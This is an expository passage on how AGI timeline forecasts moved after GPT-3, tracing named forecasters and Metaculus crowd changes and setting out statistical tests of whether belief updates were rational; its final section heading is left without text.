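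She did count some evidence from new AI systems. Deep learning had kept improving between 2020 and 2022, when it could have stopped, and results on several tests had come sooner than forecasters predicted. But she was surprised that companies hadn't done more to turn language models into useful products.

Cotra's dates have since moved earlier again. In an exchange with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave a milestone well short of transformative AI a 25% chance by 2028 and a median date of 2031 or 2032. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the disputed assumptions in her 2020 report turned out to be right, but its date was about 20 years too late.

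### What thread participants wrote later

On 26 August 2020, Kokotajlo wrote that he had thought about his forecast a fair amount and expected mostly small changes to it. About a year later, his median had moved from late 2034 to 2030. Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI moved later.

Kokotajlo also lowered his chance of transformative AI between 2020 and 2025, because one of those years had already passed and he had learned more about the practical difficulties of scaling. Using 10,000 times as much computing power would require new chip factories as well as more money. Another user was more hopeful, pointing out that the number of publicly known large language models had grown from fewer than ten in 2020 to dozens in 2021. Kokotajlo's forecast became more concentrated around 2030, so the earliest dates became less likely even though the median moved earlier.

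He now publishes forecasts with the AI Futures Project, a research group. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), his dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. His dates moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives forecasts for a world where AI development goes as fast as technically possible.

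Barnett, who wrote the general-AI question on Metaculus, had one of the latest medians in the thread, January 2079. In an undated note, he moved it to around 2060 and cut his chance of AGI arriving after 2100 from 39% to 25%. He did this mainly because he now thought the world might spend more than 1% of its GDP on AI, and he was also "quite impressed" by recent demonstrations. He still expected regulation to cause delays, and thought it would be hard to make AI reliable enough to automate management and physical work.

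Irpan changed his mind more than Barnett, even though Irpan's median moved only five years and Barnett's moved 19. Irpan's probability of AGI by his new median rose by 40 percentage points. Barnett's probability of AGI by his new median, 2060, rose by about 16 points, from about 34% to 50%, assuming his original forecast was evenly spread between its 25% date of 2049 and its median. The same calculation for Cotra gives an increase of about 25 points for a ten-year move. Barnett's median moved furthest of the three because his original forecast was so spread out.

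Barnett changed his forecast substantially again in *Updating my AI timelines*, which he wrote around the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by the end of that year he no longer had long timelines. Earlier in the year he had offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon, though he hadn't meant to become known as "a long AI timelines guy".

Roy's median moved furthest. In August 2020, he gave a 52% chance that AI would never become better than any human at any task, most likely because humanity would go extinct first or because people were living in a simulation that would stop. In March 2022, he wrote that he could now see a path to AGI by 2040, after someone had talked to him for many hours about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making existing models larger may be enough to get there. He later gave a 36% chance before 2043 and another 18% over the following ten years. GPT-3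 had been available for nearly two years by then, so it wasn't the immediate cause, and he may have been persuaded more by an argument about what its success meant than by the model itself.

### People who changed their minds at other times

GPT-3 may not have been the main turning point for many researchers. One machine-learning researcher on LessWrong originally expected human-level AI to take 60 to 90 years. The researcher shortened this to 40 to 60 years in response to AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, and then to 15 to 30 years in response to GPT-2, before GPT-3 existed.

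One commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* called ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, a "stronger update" than almost anything else they had seen from a language model. Another thought ChatGPT increased the risk from AI but saw no reason to change their forecast. Their median date for AGI was already between 2032 and 2042, and they thought the only thing missing was a way to generate better training data.

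One contributor to the August 2020 thread speculated that AGI might need only two more major breakthroughs, and added, "5 months ago I would have laughed at this". If they posted in August or September, five months earlier was before the GPT-3 paper. This is probably the closest thing in the thread to a direct account of someone changing their mind because of GPT-3, but the contributor gave no earlier forecast date for comparison.

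### When a view changes and when someone publishes it

Personal statements usually appear after the change they describe, and they can make a gradual change look sudden. On a graph of published forecasts, Cotra's median would stay flat for about two years after September 2020 and then drop by ten years. She said her post listed "fairly gradual changes" and was not a response to any particular event. She wrote it then partly because a couple of people had recently asked for her views.

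Roy said he had changed his mind before working out any new numbers. Shah's and Barnett's notes are undated. Both were written after August 2020, but either could be from 2021 or 2022, so it isn't clear whether their medians were shifting to earlier years while the Metaculus date was moving later.

Cotra's numbers varied from day to day in 2020, so some of the movement between two published forecasts may be noise. If she had happened to say 2045 that year, her move to 2040 would have been five years instead of ten.

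Readers who plotted Cotra's 2022 forecast for transformative AI noticed how rough her numbers were. She gave a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, so the probability she added per year fell to about 1.25 percentage points in the late 2020s and then rose to more than three. One reader thought the forecast would make more sense if she moved the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Another questioned the sharp drop after 2040, from almost four points a year to one. Cotra replied that developers couldn't keep increasing their spending so quickly. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s, she argued, they would already be paying tens of billions of dollars to train a model, and progress would probably slow. The reader agreed but said the drop should be more gradual, because nobody could know that the slowdown would begin in 2040.

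### The event may change along with the date

Like Cotra, Shah and Barnett changed the event they were forecasting. Shah's original forecast was for a point closer to the end of a model's training, while his later one was for when the economic effects became visible. If those effects take a few years to appear, his views changed by more than the difference between the two dates. Barnett's later forecast used a new definition of AGI, which he thought was about as hard to achieve as transformative AI or slightly easier. The new definition could account for some of the 19-year change in his forecast.

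Roy found that a small change in wording made a large difference to his sense of when AI would surpass people. AI being better than people at any task felt very far away, but AI being better at any game felt much closer, even though he thought of a game as just a task with a clear goal. He concluded that he had been doubting people's ability to specify what they wanted, rather than AI's ability to do it.

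Irpan used the same definition throughout, but readers could interpret it in different ways. In the LessWrong discussion of his 2020 post, *Alex Irpan*, one commenter argued that machines might already do most of the work in some sense, since they had taken over so much of farming. The commenter suggested defining AGI's arrival as the point when spending on computing reached 20 times total wages, but thought that this might never happen even with superhuman AI. In 2024, Irpan added that AI could meet his definition by doing 95% of everyone's work, without replacing 95% of workers entirely.

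In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil forecast the same event, which makes their answers easier to compare. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. They disagreed about how far AI could speed up research if it remained worse than people at applying what it had learned to new situations. Erdil thought this weakness would hold back both AI research and the wider economy. Cotra thought developers could get around it by training AI directly on research and engineering. All three said they would forecast earlier dates if AI became substantially better at learning one kind of video game after training on another.

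### Who writes down a change of mind?

Using the August 2020 thread reduces the risk of hearing only from people who changed their minds, because everyone in it had already posted a forecast. But they still had to come back and write about any change. Fourteen people had posted by 1 September. Kokotajlo, Barnett, Shah and Roy all later moved their medians to earlier dates. If none of the others changed their minds, the typical participant's forecast stayed the same.

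Forecasters may also feel pressure to move more or less than the evidence justifies. Cotra thought a large change could make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to stay close to her original date. But most of her friends expected AGI soon, and she had "constantly" heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She suspected most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too early, and admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she probably should have been.

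The people in the table also influenced one another. Cotra gave Irpan feedback on a draft of his 2020 post, Shah moved to a later date after reading her report, and Cotra credited discussions with Kokotajlo for some of the thinking behind her move to 2040. Their seven statements are therefore weaker evidence about AI researchers in general than seven independent ones would be.

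## Can changed minds be told apart from new forecasters?

Public information isn't enough to tell changed minds from new forecasters in 2020 and 2021. Doing so would require each user's forecasts from before and after a move, and there appears to be no published analysis of individual forecasts on either Metaculus AGI question in those years. The best evidence comes from April 2022, when the weak-AGI date suddenly moved earlier and people arguing about the change recorded how many forecasters had joined.

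### Splitting the change in an average

Suppose 20 people each give a chance of AGI by 2040, and the crowd's forecast is a plain average. A few months later, five of them have left and ten others have joined:

| Group | Number before | Number after | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 15 | 15 | 30% | 35% |
| Leavers | 5 | 0 | 20% | – |
| Newcomers | 0 | 10 | – | 60% |

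The average rises from 27.5% to 45%, a change of 17.5 percentage points. It splits exactly into the stayers' change of mind and the effects of people joining and leaving:

change = stayers' change + newcomers' share × (newcomers − stayers, after) − leavers' share × (leavers − stayers, before)

17.5 = 5 + 0.4 × (60 − 35) − 0.25 × (20 − 30) = 5 + 10 + 2.5

Changed minds account for 5 of the 17.5 points. Someone who saw only the average might think that a typical forecaster's confidence had risen more than three times as much as it did.

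Metaculus keeps the forecasts of people who stop updating them but gives those forecasts less and less weight, so the shares in the formula have to be shares of the weight rather than of the people. The weighting can make very different events look the same. If five people in a crowd of 20 who all said 30% switched to 60%, Metaculus would show a rise from 30% to about 46%, because the newest five of 20 forecasts have 54% of the weight. It would show the same rise if five newcomers who said 60% joined a crowd of 15 who all said 30% and never changed their forecasts.

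The number of forecasters would be enough to distinguish the two crowds here, since it stays at 20 in one and rises from 15 to 20 in the other. But in a real crowd, newcomers often arrive in the same week that existing users revise their forecasts, and the count doesn't show how much of the change came from each group.

### Why a median date is harder to split

If five forecasters choose 2030, 2034, 2050, 2052 and 2060, the median is 2050. If one of them then moves from 2052 to 2031, and two newcomers choose 2032 and 2033, the median becomes 2033, 17 years earlier.

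The change of mind and the arrival of newcomers together moved the median from 2050 to 2033, and either could account for 16 of those 17 years, depending on which we count first. The first one counted moves the median to 2034, and the other moves it only one more year. This happens because nobody had a date between 2034 and 2050, so the first change moves the median straight from one date to the other.

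Metaculus averages its users' probability distributions before it takes the median, so the crowd's chance of AGI by a fixed year is a weighted average of the users' chances. A change in that average can be split exactly between changed minds and new forecasters. An analyst who had the individual forecasts could therefore avoid the problem by splitting the change in the chance of AGI by 2040, say, instead of the change in the median date.

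The combined distribution doesn't show how much users disagreed, so it can't replace their individual forecasts. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* reported that the middle half of the weak-AGI forecast ran from 2029 to 2059 in February 2021. That range could have come from every user submitting the same wide forecast, in which case swapping some users for others would not have changed the forecast. It could also have come from some users being confident of a date around 2030 and others of a date around 2060, in which case the same swap could have moved the median by decades.

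Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, give an example in which two forecasters predict inflation. One might be certain that it will be between 2% and 3%, and the other that it will be between 3% and 4%. Or both might give each range a 50% chance. The average forecast is the same in both cases, although the forecasters disagree completely in the first and agree completely in the second.

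### How much turnover matters in economic surveys

Economists have a much better record of individual forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia gives each participant in its quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters a number, so researchers can follow individuals from one survey to the next.

In February 2008, the bank announced that the forecasters expected growth of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. But only 42 people had answered both surveys. Six had answered only the earlier one and eight only the later one, so some of the drop could have come from pessimists replacing optimists.

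Engelberg and colleagues tested how much this matters using inflation forecasts from 1992 to 2006. They compared the change among people who answered two surveys a year apart with the change in the whole group. The two changes were almost identical for the median inflation forecast. They differed more for the forecasters' uncertainty, which fell among the continuing forecasters in 1998–1999 and 2001–2002 but rose in the whole group.

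This is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on a median. But the survey had about 34 participants at a time, and about 25 of them typically answered again a year later. The bank also recruited them, whereas Metaculus users join whenever they like, often because of something in the news. Economists rarely disagree about next year's inflation by more than a few percentage points, while AGI dates can differ by half a century.

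### How many people were forecasting?

The known forecaster counts for the weak-AGI question are:

| When | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 20 | The Decoder |
| About mid-March 2022 | 284 | comment under Leong |
| Shortly before 12 April 2022 | 298 | forum comment |
| 12 April 2022 | 354 | comment under Leong |
| 2023 | 747 | The Decoder |
| 2025 | 1,675 | Metaculus |

The person who gave the figure of 298 didn't say which AGI question it was for, but it fits between the counts of 284 and 354.

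No published count of forecasters covers the period from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, which includes most of the time the date was near its low and all of its rise. At least 264 of the 284 people counted in March 2022 had joined since the question began. If they had joined at an even rate, about ten would have joined each month, and there would have been about 90 forecasters in August 2020. They probably joined in bursts, so the true number could have been quite different.

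### The dispute of April 2022

Several AI announcements came close together in early April 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers could get better results from the same amount of computing. One forum user argued in a post that AGI might now be three to seven years away and that leaders of the effective altruism movement should raise the alarm.

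A critic replied that the Metaculus forecasts had hardly changed in weeks, despite the announcements. The post's author answered that forecasts on popular questions take time to move, and that the AGI median had already gone from 2043 to 2039 in the previous week.

By 12 April the forecast was 2036, and Leong attributed the change to the recent papers. In the comments, Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved to earlier dates or people with earlier dates had joined. A few hours later he reported that the number of forecasters had risen by 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. AllAmericanBreakfast, another commenter, noticed that about 60 of the newcomers had arrived in the last few days, and suspected that hype about the papers and panic on LessWrong had brought them in, but couldn't tell whether they had thought carefully about the papers or were "following the crowd".

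If the count of 298 was for this question, at most 14 people joined during the week when the median fell from 2043 to 2039. There were nearly 18 forecasts that week, so a few probably came from people who had forecast before. Another 56 people joined as the median fell to 2036, which matches AllAmericanBreakfast's figure. Newcomers therefore had more opportunity to cause the second drop than the first.

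Could newcomers have caused the whole fall without anyone else changing their mind? By 18 April the median was 2033. Suppose that the earlier crowd, with its median in the early 2040s, had given a 35% chance of weak AGI by 2033. The newcomers would have had to bring the combined chance up to 50%. How confident they needed to be depends on their share of the weight:

| Situation | Newcomers' share of the weight | Chance by 2033 they needed to give |
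|---|---|---|
| No existing user forecast again | 87% | 52% |
| 70 existing users resubmitted old forecasts in the same weeks | about 50% | 65% |
| All forecasts counted equally | 20% | 110% |

If 70 of the 354 forecasters were newcomers, they couldn't have caused the fall alone under equal weighting, even if all of them had been certain that weak AGI would arrive by 2033. With Metaculus' weights, they needed to give that outcome only slightly more than a 50% chance. So the fall doesn't prove that any of the original 284 forecasters changed their minds.

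Some newcomers may not have changed their minds about AI either. Ryan Carey, another commenter, warned that the question consisted of four tasks that were "already almost solved". Someone who already believed this and first saw the question that week would have entered an early date whatever they thought of PaLM.

Scott Alexander had a different worry, noting in Astral Codex Ten that many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong. Earlier that month, Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted there that he now expected unfriendly AI fairly soon and thought it would probably kill everyone. Alexander thought the post had alarmed people more by its emotional tone than by any new argument about dates. He also knew that a LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points.

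He worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and their agreement then persuades more people. Existing forecasters in a cascade do change their minds, so even perfectly separating them from newcomers would not show whether they were responding to the papers or to one another.

People who quoted the new dates knew about the problem but had no way to correct for it. On 20 April, a user who listed current forecasts under Gaensbauer's post warned that the inflow of forecasters "should be factored in", but didn't suggest how.

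Later forecasts give some support to the view that opinion had really changed. The forecast date had reached October 2027 by December, according to New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). If the April newcomers had been an unusually worried group who soon lost interest, the date should have moved back towards the 2040s. But the number of forecasters more than doubled between April 2022 and The Decoder's count in 2023, so each new group may have expected AGI earlier than the last.

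### Are newcomers' forecasts worth less?

Halperin thought that in a market with real money, a price change would be equally informative whether existing traders had changed their minds or new traders had joined. If an AI researcher who has never traded sees PaLM and bets on an early date, the price should move, because the researcher may know something that earlier traders didn't. Earlier traders who still disagree can bet on a later date and expect to profit.

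The same can be true on Metaculus. The 20 people forecasting in early 2020 can't have had much of the world's knowledge about AI, and some of those who joined later probably understood GPT-3 or PaLM better than the original forecasters. Leaving out the newcomers would measure more accurately how much people changed their minds, but it might make the AGI forecast worse.

AllAmericanBreakfast objected that Metaculus has no financial incentives, and that people may use a forecast on such a charged question to show which group they belong to. A newcomer can enter 2028 out of alarm and lose nothing if AGI takes until 2060. An existing user who thinks 2028 is absurd also has little to gain by coming back to say so.

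This objection applies to existing forecasters too, since they don't lose money when they're wrong either. The stronger reason for caution is that newcomers choose when to join. People amazed by a demonstration have more reason to open an account than people unimpressed by it. A market would have a similar selection problem, but sceptics could make money by correcting it. That would work poorly for AGI, because few people want to tie up money for decades.

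Some evidence from economics suggests that newcomers are sometimes worse forecasters. *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2021) compared newcomers with regulars in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1991 and 2014. Newcomers' probability distributions for inflation were less accurate, especially when the analysis allowed them a few surveys to learn. Clements found no such difference for economic growth.

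Clements suggested that newcomers might struggle more with probability distributions than with single numbers because few people have practice making distributions. That could apply to Metaculus, where an AGI forecast is a distribution. But he studied professional economists, and each survey had an average of only 1.4 newcomers among 39 participants. On the weak-AGI question in April 2022, newcomers from the previous month made up a fifth of the forecasters.

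In a similar survey run by the European Central Bank, people who take part more often tend to make smaller errors. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, take this as a sign that participation isn't random. The pattern might also mean that a one-time forecaster deserves less weight than a regular one, whereas Metaculus' formula gives the most weight to whoever forecast last.

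### What this implies for 2020

Newcomers can move a small crowd's forecast more easily than a large one's. If ten people join and nobody forecasts after them, they have 25% of the weight in a crowd of 354, 45% in a crowd of 90 and 58% in a crowd of 50. The weak-AGI question probably had far fewer than 284 forecasters in the summer of 2020, so a few people who had just seen the GPT-3 demonstrations could have moved its date by many years.

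Turnover among forecasters could also explain the median's rise in 2021. As more people forecast, the forecasts from the summer of 2020 would have lost most of their weight, so newcomers who were less excited about GPT-3 could have moved the median back towards the 2040s. A stable group of forecasters who became excited and then calmed down would have produced the same curve.

Without the missing counts, it is impossible to say how likely these possibilities are. If Metaculus' records showed that only five people joined between May and August 2020, turnover would be a much weaker explanation for any fall in those months. If 60 people joined, it would be hard to treat the fall as evidence that individual forecasters had changed their minds.

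### Following the same people

An analyst who had each user's forecasts could pick a date just before the GPT-3 paper, such as 27 May 2020, and follow only the people who had forecast by then. Recalculating the median without newcomers would show how much of the later movement came from the earlier forecasters. A date in early 2020 would be less useful, because only about 20 people had forecast by then and some may never have returned.

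Even with complete records, an analyst can't tell whether people who didn't update their forecasts kept their old views. Suppose 100 people had forecast by 27 May, and 20 of them returned by August and raised their chance of AGI by 2040 by an average of 20 points. If the analyst counts only these 20 people, the average change is 20 points. If the analyst assumes the other 80 kept their old views, it is 4 points. Neither figure is quite right, because people are more likely to return when they have changed their minds, and some of the other 80 will have changed their minds without updating their forecasts.

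Engelberg and colleagues suggest calculating limits on the average change instead of choosing one assumption about the missing people. They assume that each missing person's change fell between the largest fall and the largest rise among the people who answered twice. In the example, if the 20 returning users' changes ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 40, the average change for all 100 people would be between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 36. That range is too wide to show even whether the group became more confident, and it would be wider if more people did not return.

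Johnson and colleagues keep absent forecasters in the calculation by estimating their answers from those of the people who did respond. If two economists' forecasts usually rise and fall together and one skips a survey, the other's answer helps fill the gap. In the European survey, this method was more accurate than a plain average and produced smoother forecasts. But it also relies on each person's past accuracy, which can be measured because new inflation figures come out frequently. AGI forecasts have no such results to be checked against, so the method would need major changes to work for them.

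A fixed panel, in which the same people answer the same question at several dates, avoids some of these difficulties if its members keep responding, but it can be hard to keep them responding for long. In 2004, the staff of the Survey of Professional Forecasters considered creating a panel of people who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that no one had.

Later forecasts by Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, come closer to separating changed minds from new forecasters. The group asked its members about AGI twice, and nearly the same people answered each time, so turnover can't explain much of the change in their answers. In the earlier round, they gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, and their later answers were slightly higher. The group warned, however, that members who find AI interesting might have been more likely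 to take part. A fixed panel doesn't correct for this, because the same enthusiasts answer both times.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* described a larger panel of AI experts, forecasters with strong records, and members of the public. For the first time, the panel updated its answers to a question from its first round, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. A panel like this, run in May and August 2020, would have largely answered the question about GPT-3.

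Another option is to track people who publish forecasts under their own names. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* does this for 13 people, including Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, from 2023 to April 2026. It also tracks FutureSearch's own forecasts and the Metaculus community prediction. Up to early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved theirs later and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

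The Metaculus forecast also moved to a later date during 2025. Several named people moved their own forecasts later too, so turnover among forecasters is unlikely to be the only reason for the change on Metaculus. There is no equivalent check for 2020 because the graphic starts in 2023.

The graphic has its own weaknesses. It includes only people who have published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some measure of uncertainty, which leaves out most famous figures in AI. Its creator had to judge whether the forecasters' definitions of AGI were similar enough to compare, and rounded the forecasts to four dates. The graphic also can't show that people kept the same view if they didn't publish an update.

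For 2020, the closest substitute is the known forecasts that three researchers, Irpan, Shah and Karnofsky, made before and after GPT-3. None of them reported anything like the 18-year fall in the weak-AGI date. New forecasters joining can't have affected their numbers, but the three were forecasting harder events than the four weak-AGI tests, and they are too few to represent anyone else.

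## Did the forecasts swing more than learning can explain?

The weak-AGI date fell by 18 years and then rose by 15. One swing like this can't prove a mistake, even if it looks like an overreaction followed by a correction, because a perfect forecaster would also sometimes change their mind and then change it back. As of late 2026, the rise in 2021 looks like a bigger error than the fall in 2020.

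### Why good forecasters can't predict their own changes of mind

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2040 but expects to say 60% next year. Whatever makes them expect 60% is a reason to raise the forecast today. Forecasters who have used all their evidence may still move in either direction next year, but the possible changes should average to zero.

This is why a fall followed by a rise suggests that forecasters may have overreacted. If forecast AGI dates usually become later again after exciting news has pulled them earlier, forecasters in August 2020 could have allowed for that and moved their dates less. But it would take many such episodes to establish this pattern, and 2020 and 2021 provide only one.

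The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, but not to the median date. Suppose a forecaster always gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in the next year. Their median date is always about 23 years away, so it predictably moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. Their probability of AGI within a fixed 20-year period starts at 46%. After one year, it has a 97% chance of falling to 44% and a 3% chance of jumping to 100%, so its expected value is still 46%.

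Records of AGI forecasts come only from years when AGI didn't arrive, so some drift towards later dates is normal. But this effect explains only about one year of the rise in 2021.

### Comparing movement with learning

The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned this rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They square each change in a forecaster's probability and call the sum of the squares "movement". They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%.

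On average, the movement in a rational forecaster's beliefs should equal the fall in their uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain probably isn't learning much.

One of their examples is the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, which gives a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, which gives a movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty.

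The proof is short. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A rational forecaster's average *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of AGI before 2040 goes from 40% to 60% and then to 42%. The movement is:

(0.60 − 0.40)² + (0.42 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.072

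A rational forecaster who starts at 40% should move by 0.24 on average by the time the answer is known. This forecaster has already moved by 30% of that amount, but their uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.240 to 0.244.

### What one swing can't show

The test works only on average. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a forecaster starts at 50% and gets two clues, each of which is right three times out of four. The clues agree five times in eight, and the forecast ends at 10% or 90%. They disagree three times in eight, and the forecast moves by 25 points and then returns to 50%. In that case the forecaster has made no mistake, but has a movement of 0.125 and is no more certain than before.

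A single series of forecasts therefore has to move a lot before it is good evidence of irrationality. For a question that starts at 40%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.6. Reaching 2.6 would take about 36 swings like the one in the illustration.

The equality also assumes a period chosen in advance. People discuss 2020 and 2021 because the forecast date moved so much then, and forecasters will tend to look jumpy if they are judged on the most dramatic part of their record.

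The test, which detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, may not even be the best one for this pattern. Augenblick and Rabin think it would probably be better to test whether each change tends to reverse the one before, in order to detect an overreaction that people soon correct.

Forecasts of dates raise a further problem. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of average values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if we don't know how spread out the forecasts were. The same problem affects medians. A move of 18 years is much more surprising from someone who was sure of the date to within five years than from someone whose forecast covered a century.

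Metaculus' full daily curves would solve this, because an analyst could apply the test to the probability for each year and add up the results. But only one of the published readings for 2020 and 2021, from February 2021, includes quartiles.

The community prediction also combines many people's forecasts, so it can swing as people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Random noise adds movement too. If each reading is off by about five percentage points, independently of the others, 100 readings will add about 0.5 to the total movement, which is twice the highest average a rational forecaster could have.

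Crowds can pass the test, though. In sports betting on the exchange Betfair, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after they removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Predictable swings make the community prediction less useful as a best guess, whatever their cause.

### How Metaculus forecasts have moved and scored

Individual forecasters seem to move too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement may be a lasting habit.

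On Metaculus, the excess was 25% across 5,335 questions in March 2023, and 52% across the 199 about AI. These figures cover only the second half of the time each question was open, when the crowd was larger. They are also rough, because the simple version of the test doesn't suit questions about dates and quantities, which are mixed in with the yes-or-no questions. Tests of individual questions gave no good grounds for rejecting rational updating, but a test of one question rarely can.

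Forecasts that moved more tended to be less accurate. Across 1,374 resolved questions, the correlation between movement and the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.26. For the 33 AI questions it was 0.28, but with so few questions that could easily be chance. Some questions are harder than others, and surprising news on a hard question both moves the forecast and worsens the scores of earlier forecasts, so the correlation doesn't mean that updating makes forecasts less accurate.

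A year before the answers were known, the community prediction did slightly worse than a constant 50% on 13 AI questions. It did better when scored over the whole time that questions were open. Metaculus staff calculated a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no AI questions, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. They were replying to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. They also estimated that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were close calls.

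The community prediction did better on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities. The score for a date question treats the forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("by January?", "by February?") and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

A forecast spread evenly over a question's range can be very easy to beat. On the weak-AGI question, where the range runs from March 2020 to 2200, its median would be 2110.

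### Why short questions are a poor guide to AGI

Most resolved questions are ones that could be answered quickly. In 2023, only eight resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus were old enough to show how well the crowd had predicted five years ahead. Small errors also matter more over long periods. Someone who slightly overestimates the growth in computing power may still predict next year's test scores well, but could be wrong by a decade about when AGI will arrive.

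A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 suggests that the two kinds of forecast have little to do with each other. According to the research group Epoch AI, the median forecast for AI's score on a very difficult mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

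Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the rest expected this later. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions, so a good record over one year did little to show whose AGI date was more believable.

### Did forecasters move too little in 2020?

The opposite charge is that GPT-3 deserved a bigger reaction, and that Metaculus users were wrong to move their dates later in 2021.

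Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

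But most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. That matters for people such as Irpan, who defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

Forecasters in 2020 and 2021 may have overreacted to some evidence and underreacted to other evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A hand-picked sample of GPT-3's writing was weak evidence, and so was each month of 2021 without GPT-4. The GPT-3 paper gave stronger evidence by showing that performance improved steadily with model size. Forecasters may have overreacted to the samples and to the months without GPT-4, and underreacted to the paper.

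### The four tests in late 2026

The weak-AGI question is still open, so we can't yet judge by its criteria whether the 2020 or the 2021 forecast was better. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) repeated a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that models had met three of the four criteria. He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd one and GPT-4 the SAT one, which left only *Montezuma's Revenge*.

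The claim is too generous because GPT-3 scored well below the requirement on Winogrande, and the three results came from three different models instead of a single system.

According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the game's first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, so a program that completes the level may still fail the test. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two programs built for exploration reached the last room in about 60% of runs. Successful runs typically took 42 or 43 million frames, which at 60 frames per second is nearly 200 hours of play, about twice the limit.

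General models are now very good at learning other games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI launched the model in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That slogan is not a claim that the model passes the four tests. The date may now depend partly on whether any developer chooses to run all four on one system.

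### Judging the old forecasts

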